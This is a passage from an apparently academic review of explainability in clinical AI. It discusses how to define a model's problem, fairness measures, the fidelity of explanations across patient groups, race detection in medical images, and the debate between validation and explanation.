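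Their readmission model, which relies on gender and postcode, shows why the decision has to come first. It can help a hospital choose whom to telephone after discharge but not what to do differently beforehand, and a better explanation of its predictions would not change that. The care management programme had a related weakness. As Obermeyer and colleagues note, the health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, which is a question about cause and effect. The health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which turned the question into an ordinary prediction task.

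Passi and Barocas are more critical of CRISP-DM, calling its account of how to turn an aim into a prediction problem "underspecified in the extreme". They also object that guides of this kind treat this step mainly as part of a project's first phase. CRISP-DM does tell developers to move back and forth between phases, so that objection applies more to how people use the model than to the model itself. Still, the CarCorp team discussed early on what the business wanted and later drifted from it.

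The two positions are compatible if developers re-examine the decision whenever they change the label. It helps to ask whether the decision would be right if the model predicted the label perfectly. In the care programme it would not be, because the programme would still pass over Beth even if the model predicted cost perfectly.

### Who needs to know?

Mesinovic and colleagues want clinicians and other stakeholders to check a system's objective and clinical scenario before anyone designs it. Chen and colleagues' first guideline is to specify the clinical scenario, the requirements and the end users. Both are steps a team takes at the start with a few representatives. It is less obvious that every doctor who later sees a score needs to hear why the problem was chosen.

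There is a good argument for settling the choice of problem early and recording it. A doctor on a ward cannot change the label, and a bad label does much of its harm to patients whose scores are too low for anyone to notice them. If Beth's score is below the cut-off for referral, her doctor gets no prompt and has no explanation to read.

Doctors also did little to correct the scores of the patients they reviewed. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the care programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. This is only weak evidence against telling doctors about the label, because Obermeyer and colleagues do not report whether the doctors knew that the score predicted cost.

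Some parts of the problem definition change how a doctor should read a score, so they should appear wherever the score does. "Predicted cost of care next year" and "no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count" are both short enough to print beside the number. The reasons for choosing cost, the labels the team rejected and the dates of any changes belong in a record for the people who approve the system and can demand a different label.

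Combi and colleagues suggest that occasional users often want frequent explanations, while daily users may need them only for rare or unexpected situations. Such situations include a new version of the system and a move to a new workplace. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Georgia.

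## Can explanations show whether a system is fair?

Mesinovic and colleagues extend their argument about data to the whole system, and claim that clinicians would see a model's bias if they understood every aspect of it. The US care programme casts doubt on this, because faithful attributions would not have shown its bias against Black patients.

People often confuse three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that explanations reveal unfairness, that explanations should be equally good for every group of patients, and that fairness is part of explainability.

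### Three measures of fairness

Testing whether explanations reveal unfairness requires a measure of unfairness, and researchers have proposed many. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) found 63 measures in 42 studies, only 19 of them designed for health care. Three common ones are based on quite different ideas of fairness. In the formulas below, G is the patient's group, Y is 1 if the patient has the condition, Ŷ is 1 if the system raises an alert, R is the estimated risk, and the vertical bar means "given that".

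Equal true positive rates means that the system catches the same share of true cases in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) consider it the most appropriate measure for screening, where the aim is to avoid missing disease.

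Equal calibration means that the model is well calibrated in each group, so a risk estimate of r means the same in both:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r, for every r

Counterfactual fairness concerns one patient. It asks whether a patient in group A, with recorded facts x, would have been just as likely to trigger an alert if she had belonged to group B:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

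The arrow means that G is set to that value and everything that depends on it changes too, so changing only the entry for race in a patient's record is not enough. If race affects where people live and how easily they can reach a clinic, the patient's past appointments and costs would also have been different. Nobody can observe what they would have been, so the measure depends on assumptions about causes. Some philosophers also doubt that it makes sense to change someone's race or sex and keep the rest of the person the same.

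Equal calibration and equal true positive rates can conflict when a condition is more common in one group. In an invented example, a model estimates each patient's risk as either 0.6 or 0.1, and staff get an alert at 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.6 (alert) | 500 patients, 300 with the condition | 100 patients, 60 with the condition |
| Risk of 0.1 (no alert) | 500 patients, 50 with the condition | 900 patients, 90 with the condition |
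| True cases caught | 300 of 350 (86%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The estimates are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the alerts catch more than twice as large a share of cases in group A as in group B. The hospital could catch more cases in group B by setting a lower alert threshold there, but then two patients with the same risk would get different treatment because of their group. Anderson and Visweswaran give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores were calibrated across racial groups, but its error rates differed. People can understand how such a tool works without knowing which kind of equality matters more.

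### When a readable model exposes its bias

Mesinovic and colleagues' claim holds best when a model uses group membership directly. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026), researchers planted a sex bias in the training data, then trained a logistic regression and a random forest. In the logistic regression, the bias appeared as a single readable weight of −0.733 for male patients. In the random forest, it was spread across 100 decision trees. The logistic regression was the more biased of the two, even though its bias was easier to see.

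But a large weight on age, sex or race is only a clue that a model may be biased. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) advises treating disproportionately high importance for such features as a possible sign of bias, and combining explanations with fairness measures. Age should matter in a model that predicts death. Sex can also matter for good reasons. A haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman may be low for a man, so a model that ignored sex would misjudge one or the other.

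### The patients an alarm misses

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm, and 100 patients in each of two groups, A and B, develop sepsis. The alarm catches 80 in group A and 50 in group B. For the patients it flags, the top three features are the same in both groups: high lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure.

A doctor could read all 130 charts without learning that anything was wrong. Each chart correctly shows why one patient set off the alarm, but the unfairness concerns the 20 patients in group A and 50 in group B who did not set it off. Charts for those 70 patients would not show the problem by themselves either. Software calculates attributions from the model and its inputs, without using what later happened to the patient, so error rates cannot be calculated from the charts alone.

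Counting does reveal the problem, since the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. With 100 cases in each group, the true gap is probably between about 17 and 43 percentage points. The hospital can calculate this without knowing how the alarm works, as long as it knows which patients developed sepsis and which group they belonged to. It also needs enough cases, because 8 out of 10 and 5 out of 10 could easily differ by chance.

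Mesinovic and colleagues' claim is true if "every aspect" of a model includes its error rates for each group, but then someone must already have measured the bias. They also recommend checking a model's results separately in different groups of patients, which would reveal this alarm's bias.

Explanations become more useful once someone has found the gap. Developers could compare the charts of the 50 patients in group B whom the alarm missed with those of the 50 it caught. They might find that staff had often not measured lactate in the missed patients, so the software had filled in a normal value. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a way to trace a gap to particular inputs. Developers shuffle one input's values among the patients and measure the gap again. If shuffling lactate reduced the gap from 30 points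 to 12, lactate would account for 18 points of it. Some of that fall might occur only because the alarm now missed more patients in both groups, so developers should check each group's rate as well as the gap.

Most researchers who use explanations in fairness work use them to look for the sources of bias. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) found 41 papers that used explanations to assess or improve fairness, and 32 of them used explanations for this purpose.

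### A simple model with a large gap

Anderson and Visweswaran give a real example of how little a list of important features can show. They trained four types of model to predict urinary tract infections in feverish children aged two or under. The models had only seven yes-or-no inputs, including the child's age group, whether the fever had reached 39°C, and whether the child was Black. The larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between Black children and other children was 29 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model.

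The researchers then retrained the models to equalise these rates, which reduced the gaps to between 3 and 16 points. In the logistic regression, retraining swapped only two adjacent features in the SHAP ranking of seven, giving a rank correlation of 0.96. Someone who saw only the two rankings could not have known that one model was much fairer than the other. However, a ranking omits the size of each feature's contribution. The exact gaps are also uncertain because the test data covered only 387 children.

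The neural network also shows why a small gap between groups is not enough. It caught 53% of the infections before retraining but only about 1% afterwards. The gap between the groups shrank because the network missed nearly every infected child.

### Race in the pixels

Many developers try to make a model fair by leaving race out of its inputs, or check for fairness by confirming that race has a low attribution. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) explains that low importance for a feature like race is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. Other inputs may be correlated with race and carry the same information, and LIME and SHAP do not account for these correlations.

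Medical images can carry information about a patient's race that no human would notice. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, including some from hospitals not used in training, the networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally believe that the task is almost impossible.

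The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Predicting it from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. A radiologist therefore cannot rely on a saliency map to show that a diagnosis did not depend on race.

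Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, so their result does not prove that diagnostic models use it. A network trained to find pneumonia may ignore the same information. The result also may not hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less accurately, apparently by relying on other differences between the groups of patients. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, rather than images.

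### How strong are the claims for explanations?

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. The most general is that explanations help achieve fairness, with no detail about what kind of fairness or how. Others are that explanations let people report unfairness, find its sources, reduce it or judge it for themselves. Some articles treat explanation as necessary for fairness and others as sufficient, but Deck and colleagues give counterexamples to both. Without any explanation, error rates can show that a model meets a formal measure of fairness, and people can consider a model unfair even when it is fully transparent. Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair.

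Some studies published since Deck and colleagues' 2022 literature search are more careful. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), which used SHAP and LIME alongside fairness measures, concludes that explanations identify influential features but cannot show whether predictions are equitable.

Error rates can also miss unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can pass every standard test of its outputs and still reach them by unfair reasoning. Suppose the sepsis alarm caught 80 out of 100 cases in each group, but relied on blood tests in one group and on the type of health insurance in the other. The true positive rates would be equal, but a patient could reasonably object, and the alarm might fail when insurance rules changed. An attribution could reveal this if it was faithful and someone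 recognised insurance as a bad reason.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice bias?

In the respiratory failure trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether explanations help clinicians notice that a system works worse for one group of patients.

Daish and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they studied parole instead of medicine. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole, in one round unaided, in another with an AI recommendation, and in another with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The average difference in a participant's accuracy between Black and White candidates was 26.6 points unaided, 16.7 with the AI recommendation alone, and 11.1 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

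Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps between groups when there are fewer decisions. A person who judged both groups equally well and was right 60% of the time would, on average, show a gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers did not matter, but chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. The charts also displayed a measure of bias between groups (with simulated values), which an ordinary attribution does not.

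A simple warning may help people resist an AI's bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and they took on less of its bias if they had been warned that it could make mistakes. Laboratory staff can also find bias, with or without an explanation, by comparing a system's readings with their own. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), a UK biomedical scientist described discovering that an AI system was under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations, after which staff had to double-check everything. A doctor who sees only a few patients from each group every week is much less likely to notice such a pattern.

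### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

The claim that explanations should themselves be fair has better support. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. Each method used a simpler model to imitate a more complex one. The researchers compared fidelity, meaning how well the two models' predictions matched, between groups.

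The largest gap in fidelity was in the law school data. LIME's explanations of a neural network matched the network's predictions 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than for students on average. The gaps in the medical data were much smaller. In records of 21,139 intensive care stays, the match between LIME and the original models differed by 1.1 to 1.4 points between men and women. The largest medical gap was 8.1 points, measured by AUC, when a small decision tree imitated a logistic regression. Developers usually report average fidelity, which would hide any of these gaps.

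SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its contributions always sum to the prediction. Gaps appeared when it used fewer features. This matters because a busy doctor is likely to see only the top few.

Unequal fidelity can also mislead anyone who uses an explanation to check for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when one model imitates another, the gap it shows between two groups is off by exactly the difference between its average errors for those groups. Suppose a model flags 20% of men and 20% of women, but the decision tree that imitates it flags 20% of men and 14% of women. An auditor who looked only at the tree would see a gap of 6 percentage points that the model does not have. If the errors ran in the other direction, the tree could hide a real gap.

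Researchers do not know whether such gaps harm patients. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and found that less equal explanations led to less equal decisions, but they had to use results from a different task to assume how explanations affect people. Few medical researchers have looked for these gaps. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reviewed 62 studies, of which only three compared the fairness of explanations across demographic groups.

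Most definitions of explainability imply that explanations should be equally good for different groups of patients, even without evidence of harm. If explanations have to be faithful, they have to be faithful for women as well as men. If they also have to be understandable, developers need to test them with patients who speak little English as well as with fluent speakers.

### Reasons that a patient can contest

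The strongest argument for linking fairness with explainability concerns patients who lose out when care is scarce. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) discuss AI systems that help decide who gets a liver transplant. Accurate predictions can improve the overall outcome by saving more lives, but they argue that a fair procedure also requires accountability, transparency and avoiding bias, and that unexplainable systems threaten all three. They think doctors owe patients an explanation because the decision affects the patients' health and must not be arbitrary.

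Rueda and colleagues are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who considers accuracy more important than explainability in medical AI. London points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work, and that demanding explanations might make some systems less accurate. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters and note that some systems are both accurate and explainable.

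London's comparison is more convincing for treatment than for allocation. A patient who takes lithium mainly needs to know that it is safe and that it works, whereas a patient who is refused a liver wants to know why someone else came first. If the system used another patient's blood result by mistake, she can have it corrected, and if it counted her postcode against her, she can argue that postcodes should not count. Equal error rates would not help her with either problem, because a system can be fair to her group on average and still be wrong about her.

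Besides a list of attributions, she would need to know what the system predicts, which facts about her it used, what rule turns the prediction into a place on the waiting list, and whom she can ask to reconsider. Deck and colleagues cite an account of procedural fairness with six parts: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. An explanation may help to expose bias, but correcting a decision requires a working appeal process. Her own sense of fairness is not a reliable test either. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome favoured them.

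The argument is strong for the care programme, which had a limited number of places, but weaker for a sepsis alarm, which usually does not take treatment from one patient to give it to another. In both the transplant case and the care programme, the argument makes explanation part of a fair procedure, which does not mean that fairness is part of explainability.

### Fair but unexplained, explained but unfair

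A system can be understandable without being fair, or the reverse. The logistic regression with a planted sex bias was easy to read but unfair. A neural network that nobody could follow might have equal true positive rates and good calibration in every group a hospital checked. Markus and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a separate requirement that explanations can help people check but cannot guarantee, and the evidence supports this view.

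Mesinovic and colleagues are still right that a doctor should learn about a system's bias. The hospital could tell doctors in a note that the sepsis alarm catches 80 of every 100 cases in group A but only 50 in group B, and that many of the missed patients had no lactate measurement. It would get the numbers by counting outcomes, but explanations of the missed cases could help it find the reason for the gap. Doctors would then know to order a lactate test.

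## Should one word cover all of this?

A doctor who knows that a sepsis alarm misses half the cases in one group of patients can allow for it, whether her hospital classes that information as explainability, transparency or fairness. Many researchers who agree that she should have the information still object to the wide definition of explainability. Some say it leaves the word without a clear meaning. Others say it confuses describing a fault with fixing it, or that explanations don't protect patients the way testing does.

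### What would the word still tell anyone?

Suppose a hospital committee reports that the invented intensive care model is not explainable. Under the wide definition, this could mean that doctors cannot follow the charts, that nobody knows how the developers merged the records, or that the model works badly for women. The developers would have to ask which problem the committee meant before they could fix it.

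Other words already cover most of what the wide definition adds. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) use "transparency" for how clearly the people concerned are informed about a device's intended use, development, performance and logic. Explainability is one of 27 entries in their checklist for clinicians, alongside the model's purpose, the origin of its data, the user's experience and a fairness audit. A doctor with all 27 answers would know nearly everything that Mesinovic and colleagues want her to know, without a wider definition of explainability.

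The wide definition also makes some useful questions harder to ask. Markus and colleagues describe explainable AI as a possible step towards trustworthy AI, which has to be lawful, ethical and robust. Researchers can test whether explainability helps, for instance by checking whether explanations lead developers to build fairer systems. But if explainability already includes fairness, a fairer system is more explainable by definition, so the test can't show whether explainability improves fairness.

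*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* is harsher, and complains that loose terms let some defenders of the field stay "strategically flexible" when critics confront them. For example, if a trial finds that heat maps don't help, a defender can reply that real explainability is much more than a heat map. Both this article and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* criticize only post hoc explanations, so neither is much of an argument against telling doctors about data or error rates.

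One argument for the wide definition is that the problems it covers tend to occur together. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables that nobody had selected beforehand. One strong predictor was a visit from a priest. An attribution could show this, but a doctor would need to know more. Staff presumably call a priest when they already expect a death, so the model is partly repeating their judgement. A warning that comes after the visit is also of little use for choosing a treatment, and the model may underestimate the risk for patients who don't want a priest. This one predictor raises questions about the data, the choice of problem and bias, and someone who asked only one of them could easily miss the others.

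This is a good reason to check the parts together, but a weaker reason to give them one name. Heart failure and kidney failure often occur together too, and doctors keep both terms because the treatments differ. The fixes differ here as well. Developers could remove the priest's visit from the inputs in an afternoon, but they might have to start again to make the prediction early enough to be useful.

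### Explainability by adding a plot

Supporters of the wide definition can also point to how researchers treat explanations in practice. Mesinovic and colleagues found that most studies of health records added plots or rankings of important features as an afterthought, "for checkmark purposes". Their survey includes a table of 23 such studies. Clinicians had evaluated the explanations to some extent in seven, and ten had neither a clinical nor a quantitative evaluation. (According to the survey's text, none of these studies tried a quantitative evaluation, but the table lists one for nine of them.) Supporters can argue that if explainability included the data, the problem and fairness, nobody could claim it just by adding a plot.

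However, a developer who has never compared the plot with the model's behaviour could not properly claim explainability under Markus and colleagues' narrow definition either, because that definition requires the explanation to be faithful and the developer does not know whether it is. The studies show researchers ignoring the narrow definition, but they do not show that it is too narrow.

Developers could abuse the wide definition in the same way, by adding paragraphs about the data and fairness, since a datasheet can be as uninformative as a plot. Markus and colleagues warn that people who supply explanations may have different goals from those who receive them, and may offer an empty explanation just to reassure them.

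The narrow definition has a gap, because a model that predicts cost instead of illness can still count as explainable if it comes with a faithful, readable chart. A developer could supply such a model and comply with a hospital policy that requires only explainable AI. How much this matters depends on the hospital's other requirements.

### Describing a fault and fixing it

Markus and colleagues keep fairness separate from explainability, but they give a practical reason for using explanations to check it. Clinical tasks are too complex for developers to build every desirable property into a performance measure, so a person who looks at the model's reasons may notice a problem that no measure covers. The hospital would still have to correct the problem. If it only publishes the sepsis alarm's error rates, the alarm will go on missing half the cases in group B.

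People can also take an explanation of a fault as an excuse for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research on chatbots that apologised for sexist answers. When the apology explained the bias, participants thought it justified the sexism or shifted the blame to things such as the training data. The study was not medical, but a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed might react similarly to an explanation of why her group's records were incomplete.

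The reply is that a user who cannot learn of a defect has not received an adequate explanation. A doctor in group B's ward who sees no alert may reasonably feel reassured, and an explanation that leaves her reassured has failed, however faithful its charts are. This seems right, but it only shows that developers must tell her about the defect, not that they must fix it before calling the system explainable.

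Suppose they call it explainable but unfair. A hospital with a separate fairness requirement will reject it or demand repairs, as it would under the wide definition with fairness as a condition. The two definitions lead to different decisions only when explainability is the sole requirement. Only the wide definition would then protect group B, but adding a fairness requirement would protect them more reliably, because some people may not read "explainable" in the wide sense.

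### Would testing protect patients better?

The most serious objection is to explanations themselves, not to the breadth of the word. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can meet expectations when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, on new patients from the original setting and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to reach the same goals. They also caution against requiring explainability.

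*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which Ghassemi also co-wrote, adds a logical argument. If a simple explanation matched a black-box model completely, people could use it to understand the model, which would then no longer be a black box. So any explanation of a true black box must be wrong somewhere, or nobody knows whether it is right. Approximations also tend to be worst near the model's decision boundary, where cases are least obvious and a doctor most needs help. The argument is slightly too strong, because an explanation can be correct but incomplete, as SHAP's sums are, but it does show why a clear explanation deserves suspicion.

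*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns of a different danger, that people find it hard not to read explanations as causes. A doctor may trust a bad model because its explanations match her beliefs, or dismiss a good one because they don't. For example, a doctor who saw that the pneumonia model linked asthma to lower risk might ignore its predictions for everyone, including patients without asthma, for whom it may have predicted well. The article proposes basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which test whether using a model improves decisions.

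Rueda and colleagues were replying to a 2019 argument by London that goes beyond drugs that work for unknown reasons. He held that evidence that a treatment works is often sounder than the theory of why it works, and that plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that if hospitals insist on explanations and get less accurate models as a result, patients will die.

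His argument leaves open how often doctors will act on each model's alerts. In an invented example, a readable model catches 80 of every 100 cancers and an unreadable one catches 90, so choosing the readable model appears to mean ten fewer early diagnoses. But if doctors act on nine in ten of the readable model's correct alerts and only seven in ten of the other's, they catch 72 cancers with the first and 63 with the second. Trials so far give little reason to expect explanations to change doctors' behaviour that much. Still, accuracy figures alone cannot show which model would lead doctors to catch more cancers, which is a good reason to run impact studies.

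### Doing both

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy". They argue that thorough validation should be the default, and that developers can then decide separately whether a tool needs explaining. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need explaining, but a tool that predicts complications might if doctors have to evaluate the reasons for a high risk.

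They also point out that validation through clinical trials is slow and expensive, often relies on unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. Explanations could save some of this effort by exposing clinically implausible models before a trial starts. In their 2022 preprint, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues wrote that explanations lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before the test phase, and called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control". By 2025 they wrote more modestly that models "may be discarded" this way, and called explainable AI "a useful tool". The later wording is easier to defend, since the preprint cited no evidence for the stronger claim.

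On individual patients, they reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that an explanation's usefulness depends largely on the data. A radiologist has to guess what mattered in a highlighted patch of a scan, whereas a doctor already understands body mass index and glucose. If the chart shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. This is a fair point, though it doesn't establish that doctors would use the chart well.

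Mesinovic and colleagues accept much of the objection. They cite Ghassemi and colleagues, agree that explanation methods can fail or mislead, and conclude that interpretability alone is not enough. They recommend both robust interpretability and external validation on varied groups of patients, and warn that validating a model on patients similar to the original ones may add little. They still disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues about whether developers must provide interpretability as well as validation.

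The objection also applies more strongly to feature attributions than to the other parts of the wide definition, because someone who trusts only validation still has to ask about the problem and the data. Validating a model requires choosing an outcome, a population and a moment of prediction, and nobody can interpret the result without knowing those choices. Epic and the Michigan researchers reported very different accuracy for the same sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently.

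### Painkillers, X-ray machines and blood tests

People on both sides of this debate compare AI models with drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* uses acetaminophen (paracetamol) to argue that clinical testing can justify a treatment without a complete account of how it works. Mesinovic and colleagues mention the same drug to discourage pessimism about explainability research, which is odd, because the example suggests that medicine can manage without the explanations such research is meant to provide.

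Cinà and colleagues think the comparison between AI and drugs is misguided. They suggest AI is more like a radiography machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because operators must understand the device well enough to control the ways it can fail. They add that not knowing how a drug works is nothing to be proud of, and that researchers should try to find out.

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) prefer to compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test relies on, but nobody can explain why one patient's test gave the result it did. Global explanations offer the same general understanding of an AI system, and local explanations also show why the system gave a particular patient's result. Amann and colleagues think global explanations may be enough for some uses, but riskier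 uses will regularly need local explanations too.

The 2022 preprint by Cinà and colleagues gives the best reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than drugs. A model can be biased against some groups, become less reliable when its input data change, and rely on spurious correlations, and hospitals can adopt it very quickly. A paracetamol tablet, by contrast, is the same in every hospital. But a hospital would look for most of these faults by checking the data and comparing error rates, not by reading the attributions for one patient's prediction.

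The comparison with drugs also supports providing the same information. A packet of paracetamol comes with a leaflet that explains what the drug is for, who should not take it, how much to take and what can go wrong, without fully explaining how the drug works. Doctors who accept drugs on these terms have a reason to do without feature attributions, but not without the equivalent of the leaflet. Much of what Mesinovic and colleagues add to interpretability belongs in that leaflet.

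### When explanations get in the way

Some recent critics argue that more transparency is not always better. Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, argues that the amount of explanation should depend on the task. Cancer diagnosis, treatment selection and predicting deaths in intensive care need full explanations, because the output directly shapes decisions about patients. Sepsis warnings and triage tools need a short reason for the alert. Appointment scheduling mainly needs validation and monitoring. During a cardiac arrest, a full explanation could delay lifesaving treatment.

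These categories are debatable. Missed sepsis can be as deadly as a wrong diagnosis, yet Raghupathi puts sepsis alarms in the middle group. The emergency example is about timing. A resuscitation team has no time to read a chart during a cardiac arrest, but it can learn a month earlier which patients the model performs poorly on.

For scheduling tools, Raghupathi would drop explanations of individual outputs but still require information about overall performance, failures and biases that might affect some groups of patients. Developers would then need to provide several parts of the wide definition, but not the interpretability at its centre. A rule requiring simply more or less explainability could not specify this combination.

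Markus and colleagues accept that explanations take time to design and use, and that this effort may outweigh the benefit once a model has been shown to work well. Amann and colleagues are much stricter, arguing that leaving out explainability threatens core ethical values in medicine and that good performance is enough only where explanation is impossible. Some patients may be less strict. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which the public put accuracy before explainability in medical scenarios such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explainability more in scenarios such as criminal justice.

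### Which disagreements would change what developers do?

A shared vocabulary would settle some of these disputes, but not those in which the two sides want developers to do different things.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data and the choice of problem belong to explainability? | Developers tell doctors about them as part of the explanation | Developers tell doctors the same things under "transparency" |
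| Is fairness a condition of explainability? | Developers must close an unfair gap before calling the system explainable | Developers must still close it, but only if someone separately requires fairness |
| Must developers test an explanation before claiming explainability? | They check its fidelity and try it on the intended users | They can add a plot and stop |
| Must a well-validated model also explain each prediction? | They add explanations or choose a readable model | They can release a black box |
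| Is it acceptable to lose some accuracy for readability? | They may choose the simpler model | They choose the most accurate model |
| Should doctors see reasons for every output? | They build explanations into every screen | They leave them out where they would slow people down |

The first question is almost entirely about wording. The second is too if the hospital has a fairness policy, but otherwise it is practical. The last four are practical, and widening the definition answers none of them. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* shows how important the fourth question is. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved use black-box models, so a general demand for explanations would currently mean adding post hoc ones, which the article advises against.

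The critics have the better case about the word itself. The information that Mesinovic and colleagues want doctors to have is worth providing, but separate names make it easier to see which part is missing and who has to supply it. A hospital buying the intensive care model could leave "explainable" out of the contract and ask for charts that its own nurses have read correctly, a statement of what the score predicts and for whom, error rates for each group of patients, and results from a similar hospital. If the contract requires only that the model be explainable, the hospital should define the word broadly.

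## How can a clinical system be evaluated against the wide definition?

A hospital can ask for readable charts, a clear statement of what the score predicts, and error rates for each group, but it still has to check what it receives. Researchers have tests for most parts of the wide definition but rarely use them together. Even Mesinovic and colleagues, who want explainability to include all these parts, checked published models for only a few of them.

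### What the 2023 survey checked

Their survey lists studies in six tables with 89 rows in all. Each row shows whether anyone checked the explanations clinically, whether the researchers evaluated them quantitatively, and whether the work is open access, which mostly means that the code is easy to get.

| Type of data | Rows | Clinically checked | Quantitatively evaluated | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
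| Images | 17 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Text | 34 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Genomics | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Health records | 23 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Combined data | 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 89 | 34 | 26 | 19 |

Only 11 rows have ticks for both clinical and quantitative evaluation, and 40 have neither.

The totals are approximate because six reference numbers appear twice. One of them refers to a study of antimicrobial resistance in one table and a study of Alzheimer's disease in another, which is probably a citation error. A different Alzheimer's study is ticked for clinical checking but not open access in the imaging table, and for open access but not clinical checking in the table for combined data. Removing the repeats would hardly change the proportions.

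The ticks are also easy to earn. Comparing two explanation methods counts as quantitative evaluation. This may partly explain the nine health-record ticks that contradict the survey's text, since three of those studies used both SHAP and LIME. A study earned a clinical tick if anyone had evaluated its explanations clinically to any extent.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) audited 102 studies that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. It found that 35% had used only computational measures, 8% had tested the explanations in a study with physicians, and 5% had done both. In the 2023 survey, 14 of 17 imaging rows have a clinical tick. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted as a check.

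The survey has no column for user experience, data integration, problem definition or fairness. Mesinovic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply all their guiding questions to every paper. A study could earn all three ticks even if nobody had examined its label and its model worked badly for women. The survey is good evidence that researchers seldom test explanations carefully, but it cannot show how many of these systems are explainable in the wide sense.

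### Testing the explanation

An evaluator, or anyone deciding whether to use the system, needs to know whether the developers have explained each component correctly and whether it is good enough for its purpose. A component can be explained correctly and still not be good enough, as when a hospital understands exactly what is wrong with a model's label.

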